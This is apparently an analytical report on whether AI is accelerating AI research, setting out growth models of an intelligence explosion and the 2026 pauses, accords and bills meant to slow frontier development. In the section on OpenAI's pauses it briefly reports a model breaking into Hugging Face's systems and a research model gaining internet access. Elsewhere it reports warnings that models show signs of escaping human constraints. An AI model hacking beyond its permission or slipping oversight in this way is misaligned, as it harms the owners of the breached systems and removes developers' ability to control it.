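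Tadepalli is probably right that METR's 80 percent includes some of the effect of extra compute, but the public figures don't support putting AI's share below half. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how fast its experiment compute was growing before, and if that growth was only threefold, a sixfold increase would be enough. Even then, AI's share depends on whether indirect effects count. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too, but a limit on research compute would still have prevented it.

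### What Anthropic counts

Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to company figures reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic estimated in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision.

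The 26 percent figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures a share of the work rather than of the work's value. If Claude did 26 percent of the old workload instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, they would finish only 1.35 times as much as before. Larger gains require AI to speed up the work that people still lead.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

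METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how producing eight times as much code would affect research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with the other half. Their total output rises by a factor of 2.83, the square root of eight. This result hardly changes whether coding and other work are good or poor substitutes for each other. With Greenblatt's function, research would go 1.77 times as fast.

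AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa took a central value of 1.83 and also allowed for AI helping less with the most important code. After both adjustments, Kwa estimated that researchers produce about twice as much as before, which would make research 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

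Infobae reports a much larger increase, with code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times its 2024 level. Kwa's simplest formula would convert that to 6.7 times the research output, but his result is robust only when code has grown by around seven or eight times. At 45 times, the estimate drops to 3.7 if coding and other work are poor substitutes. The estimates of 3.7 and 6.7 imply, using Greenblatt's function and Cotra's first step, that models are improving 1.6 to 2 times as fast overall.

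This is close to METR's estimate but adds little support for it. When code takes almost no effort to produce, people produce a lot they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's whole statistical method for one check. The jump from 8 to 45 within a quarter probably includes a lot of this code, though the two figures also use slightly different starting periods.

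### Why staff estimates are unreliable

METR has reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them. From February to June 2025, it ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20 percent.

The tools of early 2025 are obsolete, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools from August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results were unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed the people who would have gained most from AI. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record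 how long each task took. Becker and colleagues thought AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, but their data were only very weak evidence of how much.

Surveys do not have this problem, but their results depend on the question. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people typically thought AI had tripled their speed but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, within the period when the trial found a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the survey and the trial covered different groups.

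METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report and found that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In a larger Anthropic poll in March, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that output was four times as high with the model Mythos Preview as with no AI.

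In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt argued that the fourfold gain staff reported, if taken literally, would require AI to be as useful to Anthropic as having every employee do four hours of work every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. He thought this very unlikely, but his own forecast was too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's later estimate.

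### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

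Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a quite different account in an interview published a month later, on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements may be true if newer models changed the situation within weeks, or if AI does a large part of the work without yet making progress faster than before. AI may, for instance, be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. But the October report's measurements deserve more weight than Kavukcuoglu's general description until Google publishes an index that shows progress accelerating.

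Google's experience also shows that AI-written code is a poor sign of faster research. Google and Anthropic both now get most of their code from AI, but only Anthropic has strong evidence of faster progress.

### How much one company's figures can support

METR's assessment makes it likely that AI can speed up AI research, since a speed-up at one company is enough to show this. METR's comparison of people using Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 also found a large speed-up, without relying on Anthropic's internal data.

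The size of AI's contribution is much less certain. It depends on how much Anthropic has accelerated and how much of that AI explains:

| Total acceleration | AI's contribution if its share is 44 percent | AI's contribution if its share is 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assumed that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is a fair central estimate from METR's assessment, but 1.4 is also plausible. A factor of 1.4 would still mean 40 percent faster progress, but it would make the forecasts for early 2027 harder to defend.

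Anthropic may also be unusual. It sells its models largely for coding, the part of AI research that agents do best. Google has more compute than any other company and reports no comparable acceleration, so 1.7 is probably too high for the whole industry.

If only Anthropic has sped up, it should pull ahead of its rivals and become more likely to produce the first transformative system. That hasn't clearly happened among released models, since Google's latest have caught up. But the most advanced models in METR's data are unreleased Anthropic models, so a growing lead could stay hidden for months.

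## Whether faster AI research would feed on itself

Anthropic's faster progress could be the start of an intelligence explosion, or it could be a one-time speed-up that fades. Research speeds up as better AI does more of it, but it also slows down as it uses up the easiest ideas. A standard economic model of innovation combines both effects, and most attempts to predict an intelligence explosion use some version of it.

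### The growth model

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured so that when A doubles, a developer needs half as much compute for the same result. Let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × R^a × A^(−b)

where k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, twice the effort doubles the pace. If a is 0.5, it raises the pace by only 41 percent, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, software that has become twice as good improves at half the pace unless effort grows.

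While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(a−b)

The ratio a/b is called the returns to research. The loop feeds on itself only if this ratio is above 1, in which case progress speeds up as the software improves. If the ratio is below 1, progress slows down.

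Suppose a is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes six months:

| b | a/b | Each further doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.87 of the time of the last | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | The same time as the last | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 12.3 years |

With b at 0.8, any number of doublings fits into less than four years, unless the software reaches some limit first.

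Even a fading loop can produce a lot of progress. Suppose b is 1.25 and the switch to AI researchers multiplies research effort by ten overnight. The pace of progress jumps tenfold, then declines, returning to its old level only once the software is 10,000 times better. That improvement takes about two and a half years, compared with more than six and a half at the old pace. Returns below 1 therefore rule out endless acceleration, but not a burst large enough to produce transformative AI by 2036. The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic can't show which kind of loop this is, because adding a lot of AI labour would make progress faster at first in either case.

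### Adding a fixed supply of chips

So far the equation leaves out compute for experiments, which has a weight of 0.45 in Greenblatt's function, compared with 0.55 for labour. If a company automates its research but can't add chips, R grows only as fast as A^0.55, and the growth rate of A becomes k × A^(0.55a−b). Growth in A then speeds up only if a/b is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

This reverses the first case in the table. With a = 1 and b = 0.8, the exponent becomes 0.55 − 0.8 = −0.25, the same as in the case where each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last.

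The weights are uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight is one third, a/b has to be above 3.

But better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment that uses half the compute, they can run twice as many on the same chips. In the best case, the number of experiments grows as fast as A, and the threshold falls back to 1.

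### If compute and labour substitute poorly

Jones and Tonetti's σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another, can also measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Greenblatt's function has a σ of exactly 1. If σ is lower, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can't push research beyond a certain speed without more compute.

Tom Davidson calculated these ceilings in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, assuming that labour and compute matter equally at the start:

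| σ | Highest possible speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 1 | No ceiling |

With compute fixed, the feedback loop must eventually fade, however high the returns to research are. Research effort stops growing as it approaches its ceiling, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

Epoch AI once argued that a software explosion would soon stall, using a σ of 0.7 that economists had estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson thinks this figure is too low for AI research. Economists usually measure what happens when the ratio of workers to machines changes by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. Their estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. In a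 survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at their company were as good as its best.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that better software doesn't reduce the compute those experiments need. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so developers can now run fewer experiments of that size than they could ten years ago. Algorithmic progress did not slow as a result. This is good evidence against a severe bottleneck, although companies also hired many more researchers in those years, which may have hidden part of the effect.

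One commenter on Davidson's post objects to the ceilings in the table. If a world had today's chips but only one slow researcher, the same formula would imply that billions of superintelligences could work only a few times faster than that researcher, yet today's companies already do far better than that. The ceilings are right only if labour and compute happen to be in balance today.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that labour and compute replace each other easily if experiments of any size are useful, but hardly at all if researchers need experiments near the size of frontier models. The result therefore depends on whether research needs near-frontier experiments, which Davidson and the sceptics disagree about.

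Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, in which case limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion. He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

### Estimates of the returns

Nobody can observe a and b directly, but their ratio can be estimated from history. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just made up for the ideas getting harder to find. In the model this means that

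a/b = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort

with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. If software becomes four times as efficient while research effort doubles, for example, the returns are 2.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his own estimate with those of four other teams:

| Estimate by | Based on | Central estimate | Range |
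|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one is above 1.8, the threshold when compute is fixed. The ranges are too wide to establish whether the true values are above either threshold.

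The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models measures research effort by the number of published papers, which leaves out work that companies keep secret and ideas borrowed from other fields.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress matters most. Suppose a company's staff grows 2.3-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, and its compute fourfold. With Greenblatt's weights, research effort then roughly triples each year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the returns are 1. At Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold, they are 1.6, and at tenfold, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, they are 2.1. Passing the threshold of 1.8 would take algorithmic progress of a little over sevenfold a year, and published estimates fall on both sides of that figure.

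### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of progress, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI has already learned, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

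In his model, an explosion happens only if AI quickly becomes both cheaper to run and able to do more tasks. If AI only becomes cheaper to run, the tasks that still require people limit overall progress, as weak links do in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy. If AI only learns more tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

To estimate capability, he combined the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of the tasks in its test set. By his calculation, AI takes over about 60 percent of the research work still left to people with each doubling of the time horizon. The returns for capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though this figure may be too high because METR's tasks are tidier than most research. The returns for efficiency are only 1.07.

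When he ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, 49 percent of the runs ended in an explosion. In another 37 percent, only slow progress in efficiency prevented one. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress ended in an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability. The model also leaves out a possible shortage of compute for experiments or training, which could stop the loop. Including it would lower the share of runs that explode.

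### What one index point is worth

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, instead asked how much more research a company gets done when its best model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

In Epoch AI's data, multiplying effective compute by ten adds about 15 points to the index, so doubling compute adds about 4.5. If the returns to research are 1, as the economists assume, the loop can sustain itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

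For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which, if accurate, is about 9 percent per point. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

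The paper's conclusion depends on an older figure, from 2024, for how fast algorithms improve. It took the returns to be 1 because it assumed that algorithms and research effort both tripled each year. If algorithms now improve sixfold a year, the returns rise to 1.6 and the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 9, almost exactly what the staff reports imply. At tenfold, it falls to about 7. The value of a point is probably rising too, since, as the paper notes, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

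Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the nine, call these numbers a very loose first draft (METR, 2026). They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The loop might also speed up for a while and then stall because AI can improve only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and to help less with designing new kinds of model.

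The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. The economists think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across the board. A narrow acceleration could produce a Superhuman AI Researcher long before Top-Expert-Dominating AI. However, a narrow system might discover a method that lets models learn new jobs quickly, which would close the gap.

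### Why a million researchers are not a million times faster

A company that automates AI research could run an enormous number of AI researchers at once. If *a* is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress 1,000 times as fast. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics and another of the nine, thinks even this estimate is too high, because the formula puts no upper limit on the speed of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its output in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

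AI research has similar delays. Many of the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but they don't make a long experiment finish sooner. If each experiment takes a month and its result determines the next one, twelve experiments take a year, however many researchers the company has. The researchers also have to combine what they learn and avoid repeating each other's work.

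Better tools can raise the limit, and Trammell's example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. What matters is how fast such tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard model holds.
- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

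High returns to research are therefore necessary for an explosion in his model, but they aren't sufficient.

Trammell himself gives some of the best replies. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can read each other's notes and results immediately, so they don't need the training that new employees do. He expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. AI researchers may also get better at choosing experiments, and a team that needs three rounds of experiments instead of twelve saves time however long each round takes. But copies of today's models tend to think alike, so a thousand of them may all overlook the same idea.

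He doesn't claim that these limits will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion. Hardly anyone has measured these limits. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which adding agents stops helping.

His argument counts more against predictions of a jump to superintelligence within weeks than against a forecast for 2036, because ten years is long enough for many month-long experiments.

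### Loops that need more than software

Better AI can also increase the supply of chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. Some economists add a loop through the whole economy, in which higher output pays for more research and more chips.

| Loop | What AI improves | Who has to take part |
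|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and training data | One developer with enough chips |
| Chip technology | The design of chips | Chip designers and the factories that make the chips |
| Chip production | Factories and the machines in them | Chipmakers, their suppliers, builders and power companies |
| Whole economy | Output in every industry | Customers, investors and most other businesses |

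*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that chip design already contains a small feedback loop, because better chips run better design tools, which help engineers design better chips.

These wider loops lower the threshold for an explosion, which is 1.8 when compute is fixed. The threshold falls to about 1.3 if compute grows half as fast as software quality on a logarithmic scale, and to 1 if it grows equally fast. Most central estimates of a/b are below 1.8, and only two are above 1.25, so whether an explosion occurs could depend on the wider loops.

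Feedback loops beyond algorithms may take five to 20 years rather than a few months, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. If they began in 2028, they would take effect between 2033 and 2048, and most of that period is after 2036.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI takes over all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes only around 2060 even in the fast case, but the 2026 simulation starts with software research already fully automated. The 2026 paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion as long as AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

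### Whether a few firms would be enough

A feedback loop in software alone is the best case for a single company. The company could run it on the chips it already has, without selling anything or waiting for new factories, and its lead would grow as long as its rivals' loops were weaker. But its gains would be methods and model parameters, which are the easiest things to steal or copy.

The main bottleneck would affect who wins. If it is experiments, research speed depends mostly on the number of chips, which favours Google and the developers that rent the most chips. If it is how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, a company with ten times as many chips might be only slightly faster than its rivals. Several companies would then stay close together.

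A feedback loop in which AI improves chip technology needs the cooperation of firms that don't train frontier models. Even Google would need TSMC and ASML. Either company could slow the loop or demand a share of the gains, and so could the governments that regulate them. A loop in which AI increases chip production also requires land and electricity, as well as construction workers, at least until robots can do the building.

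The economic loop already operates within single companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend the revenue from better models on more chips. A few firms are enough to sustain the loop at that scale. For output to rise across the whole economy, however, hospitals, factories and governments would also have to use AI, so the loop would reach full strength only if AI were already transforming the world.

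## Whether firms or governments will slow it down

The earliest forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher assume no deliberate slowdown, so it could arrive later if companies or governments choose to slow development.

### What OpenAI held back in 2026

On 18 August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. One of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and its next model, Astra, seemed likely to reach the "Critical" level on OpenAI's own scale of hacking ability. The pause was due to last two weeks. By 11 September GPT-6 Astra was on sale, and demand was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers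 to its $200 plan.

On 20 September a research model got limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this second pause. That month the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did badly in tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

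The two pauses add up to less than four weeks. Shelving GPT-6.1 delayed only a public release, since a company can keep using an unreleased model in its own research. OpenAI now requires a review before staff can use a new model, which could also delay research.

Firms may keep more of their models unreleased. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their strongest internal models can be released safely, according to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Keeping them internal would delay any effect on the economy but not the capability itself, and even fewer people would have the most powerful AI. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

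### Proposals to go slower

In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Shortly before, Sam Altman had raised with OpenAI's staff the idea of a joint voluntary pause, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The companies have not yet agreed on such a limit or on how to measure ability.

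| Step | What it delays | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | One large training run | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | About a month, until GPT-6.2 |
| Keeping models internal | Public release | No set limit |
| Amodei's slower pace | Research and training | Perhaps a year or two |
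| Altman and Brockman's limits | Any model above the current limit | Until developers show adequate safeguards |

The AI Futures Project has suggested more specific rules, which the economist Li Gan compares in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026):

- Developers stop improving frontier models for a while and use all their compute to serve customers.
- They reserve at least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
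- Their researchers may only use AI models that are at least nine months old.
- Outside assessors check that no company creates more than, for example, a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month.

The second rule would leave at most 5 percent of compute for making models more capable. In Gan's scenario, a company normally uses half its compute for this and takes 18 months to get from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of the compute used. Cutting the share from 50 to 5 percent would then lengthen the 18 months to about 33, because growth in compute makes up for much of the loss. If compute did not grow and the work still took 18 months at the normal 50 percent share, the same cut would lengthen it to 57 months.

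A country that slows down alone also has to consider its rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that the runner-up would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Gan therefore allows a delay of 12 months. In his scenario, if the developer uses the extra time for safety research, the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces that risk, so these figures only illustrate why a year's delay might be worthwhile.

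Delays of a year or two would not push an early forecast past 2036, but they could push a forecast of 2035 past that date. They also threaten the second claim more than the first, because followers who are four to eight months behind could catch up if only the leaders stopped for a year.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Brockman for OpenAI. Its name suggests more than it contains, because "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out. The text, quoted at length in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), asks each company for four things:

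1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment, and that stop them from hacking in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks these controls and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

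None of the four promises limits how fast a company may develop its models or how capable they may become. An audit could still cause a delay if it found a serious problem, since the company has promised to fix what audits uncover. But according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the administration announced no way to enforce the promises, which Trump called "morally binding".

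The companies have since accepted deadlines. Each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should also have met by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

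A second voluntary agreement deals more directly with stopping. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published, developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November, including Britain, France, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. The declaration would make a pause easier to carry out but does not require one.

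### Laws and bills in the United States

American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but the federal bills are still proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the federal proposals, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the state laws.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does or would do |
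|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force | Developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar, with reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal in Congress | Government could block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
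| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The state laws may make developers more careful, but they don't limit how fast developers can advance AI. Of the federal proposals, only the SAFE AI Act would let the government control the pace of progress inside the companies. If approval were required only before release, as in the MONITOR Act, a developer could still use an unapproved model for its own research.

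Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, those parts would not apply until July 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher. The bill has only one Republican backer, and Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety. His executive order of June 2026 offers developers a government review before release but does not require one. The consultancy EY reports that the administration had dropped an earlier draft after officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation.

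### China and a possible treaty

Chinese officials have become more willing to talk about losing control of AI. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Neither statement commits China to slowing AI development.

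The Chinese and American governments disagree about who should make the rules for AI. China's president, Xi Jinping, has shown interest in a joint effort on AI governance, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Tech insiders are building bunkers*. At a summit in India in February, American officials rejected global governance of AI.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) describes a possible treaty. Countries would cap the compute used in training, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The 2025 version of the proposal describes a delay of potentially decades, which would probably stop firms from producing transformative AI by 2036. It says the treaty would work technically if countries adopted it today, but acknowledges that the political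 will does not exist. It also warns that new methods could weaken the treaty. That is already a problem for caps on training compute, since most of this year's Claude models took fairly small training runs.

### Why companies keep going

A company that stops alone may lose its place to competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic must worry first about each other, then about Google, then about Chinese developers. Politicians make the same argument about countries. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

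Investors and existing contracts add to the pressure. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases will fall due whether or not it trains new models. Its prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that the technology could pose existential risks. Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder. But OpenAI still needs private investors.

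Lawsuits put pressure on firms to slow down. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic has told investors to expect "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

A short pause could even be profitable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If the company moved all its compute to customers, it could serve them with nearly four times as much. This would be profitable only if the chips suited the work and customers wanted that much more of an ageing model. After some months, many customers would probably leave for a rival with a better model. A pause of weeks therefore does a company little harm, but it could lose its position if it paused for a year.

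### When a small number of firms helps

An agreement can remove part of this problem, because a company loses less by stopping if its rivals stop too. Agreements are easier to keep when fewer companies are involved. Suppose each company has a 90 percent chance of keeping the agreement, independently of the others. The chance that they all keep it is 59 percent with five companies and 12 percent with 20. In practice the chances are linked, since a company that suspects another of cheating is likely to cheat too.

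Trust between the companies therefore depends on inspection. Anthropic has given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has agreed to let in assessors from four organisations. These assessors could in principle tell each company whether the other had stopped a training run. At present both companies can keep confidential findings out of published reports, so a rival would have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence.

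The agreement would also have to include every developer close enough to catch up while it lasted. Five American companies could pause for three months without much risk from developers four months behind. A year-long pause would require the Chinese developers to join, or some way to deny them chips and access to American models. Competition law also generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, so the companies might need the government's permission, or a law that binds them all.

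The leading firms have moved closer together on regulation. In July Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for it. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, all three wanted independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. Microsoft went further in December with *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), which calls for mandatory government testing before the release of the most advanced models and raises the possibility of banning the most dangerous capabilities. It is much easier for a firm to request rules that would apply to everyone than to promise to stop first. Brief pauses after accidents seem likely to continue. A joint slowdown of a year or more would probably need government backing, and the current American government prefers self-regulation.

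### If a government took over the work

Transformative AI could also arrive within a decade but not be produced by a few firms, if a government took control of their research. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Even there, private companies such as DuPont built and ran major plants under government direction. Such a takeover would leave the same engineers using the same data centres, but would change who decides what they build and who may use it.

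The main reason to expect a government takeover is military. A model that can break into well-defended networks is close to a weapon, and one that outpaces any human team at AI research could give its owner a lead that no government would want a private board to control. The intelligence services are already involved, since the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines with the companies. A disaster, or the theft of a frontier model by another country, could lead to a takeover within weeks.

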